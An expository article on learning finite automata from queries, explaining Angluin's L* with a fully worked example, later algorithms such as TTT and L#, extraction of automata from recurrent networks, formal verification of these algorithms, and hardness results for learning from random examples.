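# Learning automata by queries and extracting them from recurrent networks

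## Automata, recurrent networks and the questions a learner may ask

Automata learning is the task of reconstructing a finite-state machine from its outward behaviour. The learner can give a box any string of symbols and get back a yes or no, but cannot open it. The goal is to build a machine that gives the same answers on every string, including the infinitely many that are never tried. According to a 2017 review by Fritz Vaandrager, partly reproduced in D'Souza's *Model Learning* (2020), control theorists call this problem system identification, computational linguists call it grammatical inference, and some security researchers call it protocol state fuzzing.

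In one case from Vaandrager's review, researchers treated bank cards from several European countries as boxes of this kind. They needed between 855 and 1,696 queries per card and obtained models with four to eight states. Almost every card gave a different model; only the applications on the Dutch cards were identical. More recent work replaces the card with a trained neural network. Both kinds of work use the same vocabulary, most of which dates from the 1950s.

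### Strings and finite automata

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, such as {a, b}. A *string* is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and ε is the empty string. Writing one string directly after another joins them, so ab and ba make abba. If a string is cut at any point, the first part is a *prefix* and the rest is a *suffix*. Either part may be empty. A *language* is any set of strings, so every yes-or-no box defines a language, namely the set of strings that get a yes.

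The usual definition of a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) goes back to 1959, when Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, pictured the machine as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Somebody types a question symbol by symbol and presses an "end of question" button, and a light shows yes or no. Inside the box is a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. A table gives exactly one next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol, which is what makes the automaton deterministic. The machine begins in the start state, follows the table once per symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A language is *regular* if some DFA accepts exactly its strings.

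Rabin and Scott preferred this model to the Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape, because they thought finiteness closer to a physical computer. A real machine may have billions of internal states, they observed, but the number is still finite. Finiteness also has a consequence on which all the learning algorithms rely. Write M(s, x) for the state that the machine reaches from state s by reading the string x. Then

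M(s, xy) = M(M(s, x), y),

so whatever happens after a prefix depends only on the state at the end of it. A prefix of a million symbols and a prefix of two symbols have exactly the same future if they lead to the same state.

The example throughout is the language of strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. It contains ε, aa, bb and abab, but not ab or aab. Its automaton has four states, which can be drawn as the corners of a square. The top left corner represents two even counts and is the start state and the only accepting state. The top right represents an odd number of a's and an even number of b's, the bottom left an even number of a's and an odd number of b's, and the bottom right two odd counts. Reading an a moves the machine horizontally to the neighbouring corner, and reading a b moves it vertically. On abba, the machine moves right, down, up and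 left, returning to the start state, so it accepts the string.

One way to arrive at these four states is the direct product, which Rabin and Scott use to show that the intersection of two regular languages is regular. One two-state machine tracks the parity of the a's, and another tracks the parity of the b's. Their product runs both side by side and accepts when both accept. Each of its states is a pair of states, one from each machine, so it has four. This construction does not show whether a different machine could do the same with three.

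### When two prefixes are equivalent

The answer depends only on the language, not on any machine. Two prefixes u and v are *equivalent* if, for every suffix w, uw and vw are either both in the language or both outside it. One suffix that gives different results is enough to show that u and v are not equivalent. Such a suffix *distinguishes* the two prefixes, in the terminology of *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026).

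In the example language the suffix a distinguishes the prefixes a and b, since aa is in the language and ba is not. No suffix distinguishes a from bab. Both have an odd number of a's and an even number of b's, and whatever repairs the one repairs the other. Sorting all strings in this way produces four classes:

| Class of prefixes | Shortest member | followed by ε | followed by a | followed by b |
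|---|---|---|---|---|
| even a's, even b's | ε | yes | no | no |
| odd a's, even b's | a | no | yes | no |
| even a's, odd b's | b | no | no | yes |
| odd a's, odd b's | ab | no | no | no |

The four rows differ from each other, so three short suffixes are enough to prove that the classes are distinct. But no finite table can by itself prove that two prefixes are equivalent, because equivalent prefixes must agree under every suffix, and there are infinitely many. Two prefixes whose rows match under these three suffixes might still differ under a longer one.

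The *Myhill-Nerode theorem*, which bears the names of John Myhill and Anil Nerode, connects the classes to machines. It has two parts:

- A language is regular if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes.
- The number of classes then equals the number of states of the smallest DFA for the language.

Suppose first that some DFA accepts the language. If two prefixes lead to the same state, the same suffixes lead to acceptance from both, so the prefixes are equivalent. The DFA therefore has at least as many states as there are equivalence classes. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* state this in a form that is useful to a learner. If every two prefixes in a set can be distinguished by some suffix, the set has at most as many prefixes as the smallest DFA has states.

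For the other direction, we can build a machine whose states are the classes. The class of ε is the start state, a class is accepting if its members belong to the language, and reading the symbol x in the class of u leads to the class of ux. The choice of u does not matter, because if v is in the same class and some suffix w distinguished ux from vx, then xw would distinguish u from v. The resulting machine has one state per class and is unique up to the names of the states. Stan and colleagues call it the *canonical* DFA of the language. No three-state machine exists for the example, since the table shows four classes.

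Some simple languages have infinitely many classes. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of strings made of n zeros, a one, and n more zeros, for any n. Adding the suffix 100 to the prefix 00 gives a string in the language, but adding it to 000 does not. A suffix of the same form separates any two blocks of zeros of different lengths. Each block therefore needs its own state, so no finite machine can recognize the language. A learner whose box holds such a language can at best find a DFA that agrees with it on some of the strings.

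The theorem is valuable for learning because it defines states by answers. A learner cannot see the machine's states, but it can check whether uw and vw get the same answer for a given suffix w. In the smallest machine, u and v lead to the same state exactly when the answers match for every w. In *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, Fisman calls the correspondence between states and classes the *residuality property* and observes that inference algorithms typically rely on it.

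### Queries and the teacher

How much the learner can do depends on what it may ask the *teacher*, which can be a person, a program or a physical device. In a *membership query*, the learner names a string and the teacher answers yes or no. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a *counterexample*, a string on which the proposal and the target disagree. The computer scientist Dana Angluin called a teacher who answers both kinds of query *minimally adequate* in the 1987 paper that introduced L*, an algorithm that learns DFAs from such a teacher.

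Suppose the target is the example language and the learner proposes the two-state machine that accepts every string with an even number of a's. The teacher might return b, or aab, or some string of 1,001 symbols with an even number of a's and an odd number of b's. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the query so that the teacher may return any counterexample, so a learning method has to succeed even when the one it gets is long or uninstructive.

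The teacher answers a membership query by running the box once, after resetting it to its start state if it is a physical device. An equivalence query concerns all strings at once, but a teacher who has the target as an automaton can still answer it by checking finitely many. Rabin and Scott proved that if two automata with r and s states differ at all, they differ on some string shorter than r times s. For a target of four states and a proposal of two, the teacher therefore needs to check only strings of up to seven symbols. When nobody has an automaton for the box, the bound helps only if someone can put an upper limit on the number of states the box could have.

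Most of machine learning works with random labelled examples, a weaker source of information. Angluin describes this source as an oracle that takes no input. Each call draws a string from a fixed probability distribution, which the learner may not know, and returns it with its correct label, so the learner cannot choose which strings it sees. The standard of success is also weaker. Under the criterion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the learner fixes two small numbers α and δ and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a hypothesis that disagrees with the target on a fresh random string with probability at most α. For learning with queries, Angluin requires *exact* identification, meaning that the learner gets one final guess, which must be right on every string.

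The gap between the two standards can be wide. If the distribution puts almost all its weight on strings without any b, the two-state machine for an even number of a's is an excellent PAC hypothesis for the example language, although it is wrong about b, bbb, aab and infinitely many others. Queries also help computationally. L* learns DFAs efficiently with queries, whereas researchers believe that no efficient algorithm learns them from random examples alone. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, describe a strong computational separation between interactive and non-interactive learning.

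### Recurrent networks and probabilistic models

Neural networks stood at the beginning of automata theory. Rabin and Scott name the "nerve-nets" of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, idealised networks of neurons, as one of the first definitions equivalent to the finite automaton. The modern *recurrent neural network* (RNN) has the same outline as a DFA with real numbers in place of states. It keeps a vector h, its *hidden state*, and an update function g computes the next vector from the current one and the incoming symbol:

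hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

A further function turns the hidden state into an output. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) call the network and this function together an *RNN-acceptor* if the output is either accept or reject. They remark that it can be read as a deterministic state machine with possibly infinitely many states.

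Such a network is easy to construct by hand for the example language. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers that starts at (1, 1). Reading a flips the sign of the first number, reading b flips the sign of the second, and the network accepts when both are positive. Only four vectors occur, one for each corner of the square. Training does not guarantee such a simple arrangement. Networks used in practice have hidden states with hundreds or thousands of entries, and two equivalent prefixes may well lead to different vectors. Weiss and colleagues point out that membership queries are still trivial to answer by running the network on the string, but they consider the equivalence query likely to be intractable.

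Other boxes deal in probabilities. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a random process that moves among a finite number of unseen states and emits a symbol from each. Three ingredients specify it: the probabilities μ of the initial states, the probabilities T of moving from one state to another, and the probabilities O of emitting each symbol in each state. The probability of a string x₁…xₙ is a sum over all the paths that the hidden states could have taken,

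Pr[x₁…xₙ] = Σ μ(s₁) O(x₁|s₁) T(s₂|s₁) O(x₂|s₂) ⋯ T(sₙ|sₙ₋₁) O(xₙ|sₙ).

A prefix determines the state of a DFA, but in an HMM it only makes some states more likely than others. For example, an HMM might have two hidden states, equally probable at the start, and stay in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. The first state emits a with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and otherwise they emit b. The probability that the next symbol is b is 0.45 at the start. It falls to about 0.27 after the prefix a, because the a is evidence for the first state, and to about 0.21 after aa. Each further a changes the forecast a little more, so even this small model has infinitely many prefixes with different distributions over what follows, and the number of Myhill-Nerode classes no longer measures its size. However, each of these distributions is a weighted mixture of the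 same two, one for each hidden state.

Here, a *language model* is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next symbol after each prefix. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, so Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, can treat a language model as a distribution over strings of a fixed length. An HMM is a language model in this sense, and so is an RNN whose output function returns next-symbol probabilities. Liu and Moitra describe HMMs as in some ways the original language models, referring to Claude Shannon's 1951 work.

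Membership queries must be adapted for such targets, because the answer is no longer a plain yes or no. Kakade and colleagues define two replacements. With an *exact conditional probability oracle*, the learner supplies a prefix and a continuation and receives the probability of the continuation given the prefix. With a *conditional sampling oracle*, it supplies only a prefix and receives one random continuation, drawn according to the target's probabilities. The second oracle is much weaker, because the learner has to estimate from repeated samples the probabilities that the first returns directly. Most long continuations are so improbable that repeated sampling alone doesn't give a useful estimate of their probabilities.

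The user of a deployed language model has roughly this second kind of access. Companies often keep the weights and even the architecture secret, but, as Liu and Moitra note, they let users send queries and receive labels or completions, sometimes with confidence scores. The prompt serves as the prefix and the completion as the sampled continuation, but the user cannot make equivalence queries.

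## How Angluin's L* algorithm builds an automaton from queries

A learner needs one prefix from each Myhill-Nerode class, and enough suffixes to tell the classes apart, to find the smallest DFA for a hidden language. It starts with neither and does not know how many classes there are. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) organised the search around an *observation table*, which gains rows as the learner finds new states and columns as it finds new suffixes.

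### The observation table

The learner keeps a finite set S of prefixes and a finite set E of suffixes, both containing only ε at the start. The table has one column for each suffix in E. Its upper rows are for the prefixes in S, and its lower rows are for the *extensions*, the strings formed by appending one symbol to a prefix in S, except those already in S. The entry in row u and column v is 1 if uv is in the language and 0 otherwise, and the learner fills it in with a membership query for uv. The notation row(u) means the sequence of entries in the row for u.

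The upper rows stand for the states found so far, and the lower rows help show where the transitions lead. Prefixes with different rows lead to different states of the smallest DFA. The learner treats prefixes with equal rows as equivalent until a later suffix separates them.

Before the learner can read off an automaton, the table must have two properties:

- It must be *closed*: every lower row also occurs among the upper rows. If the row of some extension sx does not, a transition leads to a state that has no representative yet. The learner moves sx into S and adds the extensions of sx to the lower part.
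- It must be *consistent*: if two prefixes s and t in S have the same row, then sx and tx also have the same row for every symbol x. If sx and tx differ in the column of some suffix e, then xe is a suffix that distinguishes s from t. The learner adds xe to E.

The automaton then has one state for each distinct upper row. Its start state is row(ε), and a state is accepting if its entry in the ε column is 1. The symbol x leads from row(s) to row(sx). Closedness guarantees that row(sx) is one of the states, and consistency guarantees that all prefixes s in S with the same row lead to the same next state. The learner submits this automaton as an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to S, fills in the new entries and repairs the table again.

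### A complete run

The target is again the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The teacher gives the same counterexamples as in Aparanji's slides *Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets*. The first table needs three membership queries, for ε, a and b.

| | prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| extension | a | 0 |
| extension | b | 0 |

The table is not closed because the extension a has row 0, which does not occur in the upper part. The learner moves a into S and queries aa and ab.

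| | prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| S | a | 0 |
| extension | b | 0 |
| extension | aa | 1 |
| extension | ab | 0 |

Now both rows, 1 and 0, occur in the upper part, and no two prefixes in S share a row, so the table is closed and consistent. The automaton has two states. Both symbols lead from the start state to the rejecting state. From the rejecting state, a leads back to the start state and b leads to the rejecting state again. The automaton therefore rejects bb, although bb is in the language. The teacher returns bb, and the learner adds b and bb to S.

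| | prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| S | a | 0 |
| S | b | 0 |
| S | bb | 1 |
| extension | aa | 1 |
| extension | ab | 0 |
| extension | ba | 0 |
| extension | bba | 0 |
| extension | bbb | 0 |

The prefixes a and b have the same row, but aa has the entry 1 and ba has the entry 0. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the symbol a followed by the suffix ε separates the two prefixes. The learner adds the suffix a to E. (It could equally have chosen b, since ab and bb differ too.)

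| | prefix | ε | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 | 0 |
| S | a | 0 | 1 |
| S | b | 0 | 0 |
| S | bb | 1 | 0 |
| extension | aa | 1 | 0 |
| extension | ab | 0 | 0 |
| extension | ba | 0 | 0 |
| extension | bba | 0 | 1 |
| extension | bbb | 0 | 0 |

The upper part now contains three distinct rows, and the table is closed and consistent. In the resulting automaton, the prefixes b and ab lead to the same state because both have the row 00. On abb, the automaton moves from the start state to the state of a, then to the state of b, then back to the start state, so it accepts. But abb contains only one a, so the teacher returns it as a counterexample, and the learner adds ab and abb to S.

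| | prefix | ε | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 | 0 |
| S | a | 0 | 1 |
| S | b | 0 | 0 |
| S | bb | 1 | 0 |
| S | ab | 0 | 0 |
| S | abb | 0 | 1 |
| extension | aa | 1 | 0 |
| extension | ba | 0 | 0 |
| extension | bba | 0 | 1 |
| extension | bbb | 0 | 0 |
| extension | aba | 0 | 0 |
| extension | abba | 1 | 0 |
| extension | abbb | 0 | 0 |

With b and ab both in S, the mistake shows up as an inconsistency. Their rows are equal, but appending b to each gives bb, with the row 10, and abb, with the row 01. These two rows differ in the ε column, so the learner adds the suffix b.

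| | prefix | ε | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S | b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | bb | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | abb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| extension | aa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| extension | ba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| extension | bba | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| extension | bbb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| extension | aba | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| extension | abba | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| extension | abbb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

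The four distinct rows correspond to the four classes of the language, and the transitions form the square described earlier. The teacher confirms the automaton. The final table has 39 entries, but many of them repeat a string. For example, abb appears both as prefix ab with suffix b and as prefix abb with suffix ε. A learner that stores the teacher's answers therefore asks 27 membership queries, plus three equivalence queries.

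A teacher that returned different counterexamples would have led to a different table. In _A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean_, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) ran their program on the same language and got the counterexamples bb and bab. The three-state automaton wrongly accepts bab as well. The run still ended with the same four states.

### Why every failed guess adds a state

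The guesses in the run had two, three and four states. For every regular language, each guess has more states than the one before, whatever counterexamples the teacher picks.

Let n be the number of states of the smallest DFA for the target. Prefixes with different rows are inequivalent, so the upper part never has more than n distinct rows. Both repairs increase the number of distinct upper rows. Closing the table adds a row that the upper part lacked, and a new suffix splits two rows that were equal. The learner never deletes a column, so rows that differ continue to differ, and the repairs must eventually end because the number of distinct upper rows cannot exceed n.

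Mascherbauer and Aichernig give a direct argument that a counterexample always forces a repair. Let H be the failed guess and c the counterexample, and suppose that the table is still consistent after the learner has added all the prefixes of c. Then for every prefix p of c, row(p) is the state that H reaches on p. This is true for ε. If it is true for p, and x is the next symbol of c, take a prefix s from the old S whose row is that state. Since p and s have the same row, consistency means that px and sx also have the same row, and row(sx) is the state H moves to on x. The claim therefore holds for px and, by induction, for c itself. But then H accepts c exactly when the ε entry of row(c) is 1, that is, when c is in the language. This contradicts c being a counterexample, so the table must have become inconsistent, and the repair produces at least one new state.

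The first guess has at least one state. A guess with n states cannot fail, because its failure would lead to n + 1 distinct rows. So there are at most n − 1 failed guesses, and n equivalence queries suffice.

The number of membership queries follows from the size of the table. Let k be the number of symbols in the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. S starts with one prefix, gains at most n − 1 through closing and at most m from each failed guess, so it never has more than n + m(n − 1) members. Each member contributes its own row and up to k extensions. E has at most n suffixes, because each new suffix adds a state. The number of entries is therefore at most

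(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n,

which is of order k·m·n². For the example, with k = 2, m = 3 and n = 4, the bound is 156, well above the 27 queries in the run.

Angluin also proved that the automaton read from a closed and consistent table reproduces every entry of the table, and that any other DFA that does so has more states, unless it is the same machine with its states renamed. The theorem requires S to contain every prefix of its members and E to contain every suffix of its members. Mascherbauer and Aichernig looked for ways to drop these conditions to save queries, but found small tables on which the theorem then fails. If the language contains only the string ab, then S = {ε, ab} and E = {ε} give a closed and consistent table, but the accepting state row(ab) cannot be reached from the start because the prefix a is missing from S. The automaton therefore rejects ab, although the table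 has a 1 for it.

### Finding one useful suffix in a counterexample

Adding every prefix of the counterexample is wasteful. In the last table above, bb has the same row as ε, and abb has the same row as a, so S has six members for four states. A counterexample of 1,001 symbols could make the learner add 1,001 prefixes, each with its own extensions and a full row of entries, even if the failed guess had just one wrong transition.

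Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, found a way to locate such a transition by binary search. Every state of the guess has a representative, the prefix in S that the learner uses to reach it. Cut the counterexample after its first i symbols, replace those symbols by the representative of the state that the guess reaches on them, and ask a membership query about the result. If the guess were correct, this replacement would never change the answer. For the three-state guess and the counterexample abb, the replacements are as follows:

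| symbols replaced | representative | remaining suffix | string asked | in the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | abb | abb | no |
| 1 | a | bb | abb | no |
| 2 | b | b | bb | yes |
| 3 | ε | ε | ε | yes |

The first and last answers always differ. With nothing replaced, the string is the counterexample itself, so the answer is the correct one. With everything replaced, the answer is the wrong one that the guess gives for the counterexample. The answer must therefore change somewhere in between, and here it changes at the second symbol. In the guess, ab and b are equivalent, but adding the suffix b to each produces strings with different answers. The learner adds the suffix b to E and the prefix ab to S, and never needs abb in S.

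To find a position in the counterexample where the answer changes, the learner asks about the middle position, keeps the half whose two ends have different answers, and repeats. This works even if the answer changes more than once. A counterexample of 1,001 symbols takes about ten queries.

The University of Oxford notes derive the number of membership queries this version needs. S holds exactly one prefix per state, so no two prefixes in S share a row and the consistency check is unnecessary. Filling the table takes at most (k + 1)n² queries, and the binary searches add about n·log₂ m. For a machine with 50 states, ten symbols and counterexamples of 1,000 symbols, the bound falls from about 27 million membership queries to about 28,000.

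Because this method adds a long suffix to E without its shorter suffixes, Angluin's theorem no longer applies, and a guess may contradict the learner's own table. This happens in an example in the Oxford notes, though the notes don't mention it. The target is the set of strings in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first guess rejects everything, and the teacher returns bbb. The search adds the prefix b and the suffix bb. The table now records that bbb is in the language, but the second guess still rejects it, so the teacher returns bbb again. The learner could have found this counterexample itself by checking the guess against the answers it had already received.

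### Trees instead of tables

A learner that uses a table has to fill in every column for every row, even when the first few entries already show which state a prefix leads to. Later algorithms mostly differ from L* in how they store the answers. In *How to handle long counterexamples*, Kruger sorts the learners into those that use tables, those that use discrimination trees, and L#, which uses an observation tree. The best of them share the worst-case bound of order kn² + n·log m. In practice, they differ in how far they stay below that bound and in how long their queries are.

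Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani introduced the *discrimination tree*, whose inner nodes carry suffixes and whose leaves carry the representatives of the states. To find the state of a new prefix u, the learner starts at the root and asks whether u followed by that node's suffix is in the language. It takes the branch for the answer and repeats the process until it reaches a leaf. For the example language, the root might carry ε, with the leaf ε on its yes branch and a node for the suffix a on its no branch. That node's yes branch leads to the leaf a, and its no branch leads to a node for the suffix b, which separates the leaves b and ab.

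With this tree the learner needs one query to place aa, since a yes at the root is enough. It needs two queries for abb and three for ba. Once the four representatives are in place, five of the eight transitions still need checking (aa, ba, bb, aba and abb). The learner can place them with ten queries using the tree, whereas a table with three columns needs fifteen entries. The number of queries saved depends on the tree's shape. If the tree branches evenly, a prefix passes about log₂ n nodes, but if it is one long chain, a prefix may pass n − 1.

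Long counterexamples cause a second kind of waste. Binary search may return a suffix of nearly a thousand symbols, and if that suffix stays at a node, every later prefix that passes the node has to be followed by the same thousand symbols. Isberner, Howar and Steffen introduced TTT in *The TTT Algorithm* (2014) to avoid this. It uses three trees: one for the representatives, one for discriminating between them, and one for the suffixes. TTT treats a long suffix from a counterexample as provisional and replaces it with a shorter one, formed by putting a single symbol in front of a suffix already in use. According to *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), a report on a widely used software library for automata learning, the resulting sets of representatives and suffixes have no redundant members. The set of representatives contains all prefixes of its members, and the set of suffixes contains all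 suffixes of its members. L* loses this last property under Rivest and Schapire's method.

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that replaces tables and discrimination trees with an *observation tree*. Each path from the root is a string the learner has tried, and each node records the result. L# learns *Mealy machines*, which emit an output symbol for every input symbol, but the idea carries over directly to DFAs.

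L* and its descendants treat two prefixes as equivalent until something separates them. L# instead records only *apartness*. Two nodes in the tree are apart if the learner has tried the same suffix from both and seen different results. Nodes that are apart must correspond to different states of the hidden machine.

The learner maintains a *basis*, a set of nodes that are all apart from each other, and a *frontier*, the nodes one symbol beyond the basis. It applies four rules:

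1. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it represents a new state and joins the basis.
2. If a basis node lacks a successor for some symbol, the learner tries that symbol.
3. If a frontier node could still be either of two basis nodes, the learner takes a suffix that separates those two and tries it from the frontier node.
4. If every basis node has all its successors and every frontier node could be some basis node, the learner builds a guess and checks it against the tree. If the two agree, it asks an equivalence query, and it shortens any counterexample by binary search.

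The third rule always eliminates at least one candidate. Suppose the basis contains ε, a and b, and the learner knows about ab only that it is not in the language. That rules out ε but not a or b. The suffix a separates the prefixes a and b, since aa is in the language and ba is not. The answer for aba must therefore differ from the answer for aa or the answer for ba. Since aba is not in the language, ab is apart from a, and only b remains as a candidate. The learner then builds the same three-state guess as in the run above, and the counterexample abb shows that ab is a separate state. Because L# uses only suffixes that rule out a candidate, it never asks a question merely to complete a row. The check in the fourth rule also prevents it from submitting a guess that its own answers contradict, as happened with bbb in the Oxford example.

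The learner can use the whole tree to plan queries, so it can also use an *adaptive distinguishing sequence*, in which each input depends on the outputs so far. In one of Vaandrager and colleagues' examples, the learner needs only one adaptive query to identify which of five known states a frontier node matches, but would need at least two queries with fixed suffixes.

Vaandrager and colleagues compared L# with the tree-based learners TTT and ADT, and with L* using Rivest and Schapire's counterexample processing. The targets were models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states, and each experiment ran 100 times. L* sent the most symbols during learning. Plain L# did no better than TTT or ADT, but with adaptive sequences it was among the fastest on every model. L# needed between kn and 4kn queries, or one to four for each frontier node, far fewer than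 the worst case of order kn². However, all the algorithms performed similarly once the researchers included the tests that replaced equivalence queries, because testing took most of the effort. The L# prototype stores everything in a tree, and it could not learn a benchmark with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would need about 25 million nodes.

### Machine-checked proofs

In 2026, Mascherbauer and Aichernig published the first machine-checked proof that the classical L* algorithm is correct. Earlier proofs existed only on paper, separate from the programs that people ran. Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so their theorems apply to the executable code. The development has around 2,400 lines, roughly three quarters of which are proofs.

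The formal version separates two requirements on the teacher that the usual definition combines. A teacher is *sound* if every counterexample it gives is genuine, and *complete* if it never confirms a wrong guess. Soundness is enough to prove that L* stops and that its result has no more states than the smallest DFA for the target. Only the proof that the result is correct needs completeness. In their own run, Mascherbauer and Aichernig used a teacher that was only sound, since it tested each guess on 500 random strings of ten symbols. They could still prove the result correct afterwards because it had four states, as many as a DFA they knew to accept the language, and by their uniqueness theorem the two machines had to be the same.

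They wrote the core of the formalisation themselves. In a later revision, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 added the final theorems on correctness, minimality and uniqueness, and the direct argument about inconsistency given above. Lean checks these proofs like the others, so human reviewers need only check that the theorems state what they are meant to.

Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, used the proof assistant Agda to establish how many queries L# needs. The difficulty is that the bound depends on the size of a machine that the learner does not have. Wissmann therefore reasons about all machines that are still compatible with the answers. For every candidate machine there is a fixed number of queries after which either the teacher has accepted a guess or the answers have ruled that candidate out. For L#, this number is

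(k + 1)·n·(n + 1) + (n + 1)·⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Unlike the bound of order kn² + n·log m, the formula has no unspecified constant. It counts queries of both kinds. For the largest model in Vaandrager and colleagues' experiments, with 66 states and 13 inputs, and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, it gives 62,579. Their own measurements imply at most 3,432 output queries for a model of that size. Wissmann proved the bound for a teacher who reveals only the last output symbol of each query, which is all that a DFA learner gets, so the guarantee does not depend on the fuller answers that L# normally receives.

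### Using what is known about errors

The factor k appears in these bounds because the learner has to try every symbol in every state. This takes many queries when a system has hundreds of possible inputs, and it is often pointless. During the opening handshake of a network protocol, for example, most messages only produce an error, and everything sent afterwards produces errors too. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) adapts L# to systems where errors are permanent in this way.

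The simplest variant stops a query at the first error and does not explore beyond it. The others also use a *reference*, a DFA that describes in advance which inputs avoid errors. A reference is sound if every string it rejects leads to an error, and complete if it rejects every string that leads to an error. With a sound reference, the learner can skip the rejected strings and tell some states apart without a query. In a toy version of TLS, a reference that is both sound and complete reduces the test strings from seven to one, which is two symbols long.

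Kruger and colleagues counted the symbols sent, including those for testing, and stopped each run at one million. Their largest model of a component from a lithography machine, which makes computer chips, had 115 states. With a sound and complete reference, the learner needed 8,368 symbols on average. Without a reference, the variant that stops at errors had found 73 states when it reached the limit, and ordinary L# had found 27. On the 18 TLS models, the learner's first guess was correct when it had a sound and complete reference.

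Such good references are rarely available. Kruger and colleagues extracted theirs from models they already knew, which they consider realistic for only one of their three groups of benchmarks, monitors computed from a known hidden Markov model. For TLS, they also wrote references by hand from the public specification. These were sound but incomplete, and they still reduced the number of symbols compared with stopping at errors alone. They also tested references that ChatGPT-5 produced from the specification or that a program inferred from 10,000 random traces, using a variant that does not assume the reference is correct. These references usually made little difference.

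Trusting an incorrect reference can lead the algorithm to learn an incorrect model. When Kruger and colleagues redirected four transitions in a correct reference, the variant that assumes soundness learned an incorrect model in 55.6% of runs, and the variant that also assumes completeness did so in every run.

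## What each kind of query contributes, and what remains hard without it

L* needs both membership and equivalence queries. Learning becomes much harder with only one kind, or with random labelled strings in place of both, and the reason differs in each case.

### Random examples alone

When a learner has only a finite list of labelled strings, finding the smallest DFA that agrees with all of them is NP-hard, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1978. An efficient method for this problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

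Gold's proof starts from a satisfiability problem, but graph colouring gives a shorter argument of the same form if the alphabet may grow with the problem. The task is to colour the points of a graph with as few colours as possible, so that points joined by a line have different colours. The alphabet has one symbol for each point and one for each line. For each line e between points p and q, the data contain the string pe, labelled yes, and the string qe, labelled no. A DFA that fits the data must be in different states after p and after q, because the same symbol e then leads to different answers. The state reached after each point's symbol can therefore serve as that point's colour.

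Conversely, a colouring with two or more colours gives a DFA with one state per colour. One state is both the start state and the only accepting state. From the start state, each point's symbol leads to the state for its colour. The symbol e leads from the state for p's colour to the accepting state, and from the state for q's colour to a rejecting one. So the smallest DFA has exactly as many states as the graph needs colours, and finding that number is NP-hard.

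The difficulty is that the data do not include the answer for e after some third point r, and which states the learner can merge depends on how it fills in such missing entries. L* avoids this problem because it can get each missing answer with a membership query.

Gold's theorem concerns the smallest DFA, but a learner that only has to predict labels could use a larger one. In 1989 Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed that even a DFA polynomially larger than the smallest is hard to find for worst-case data. That year, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that learning to predict the labels is hard whatever form the predictor takes, assuming that cryptosystems such as RSA are secure.

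In RSA, a public key encrypts messages and a secret key decrypts them. Anyone can encrypt a random message with the public key and record the ciphertext together with the message's last bit. Each such pair is a random labelled example of the rule "the last bit of the decrypted message". If a learner could predict this bit for new ciphertexts even slightly better than chance, anyone could use its predictions to recover whole messages without the secret key, by methods cryptographers had already found.

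The rule must also fit into a small DFA. Decryption multiplies certain powers of the ciphertext, and whoever prepares the examples can compute these powers in advance and include them in the string. The multiplication then needs so little memory that a machine with polynomially many states can do it if it can read its input many times. A DFA reads its input only once, so each example repeats the same input many times. A DFA of polynomial size can then compute the label, with the secret key built into its transitions. An efficient algorithm for predicting DFAs from random examples would therefore break RSA.

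### Random automata

The cryptographic argument concerns specially constructed DFAs, while *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) considers typical ones. The automaton has n states and two letters, and each transition leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. The learner receives uniformly random words of one fixed length, with one label per word. For any fixed β, Cheng gives a polynomial-time algorithm that, for large n, works on all but a fraction less than 1/n^β of the transition tables. It predicts the labels of new words to any desired accuracy, whatever the start state and accepting states. Earlier average-case algorithms used more information, such as a label after every letter or the state reached at the end.

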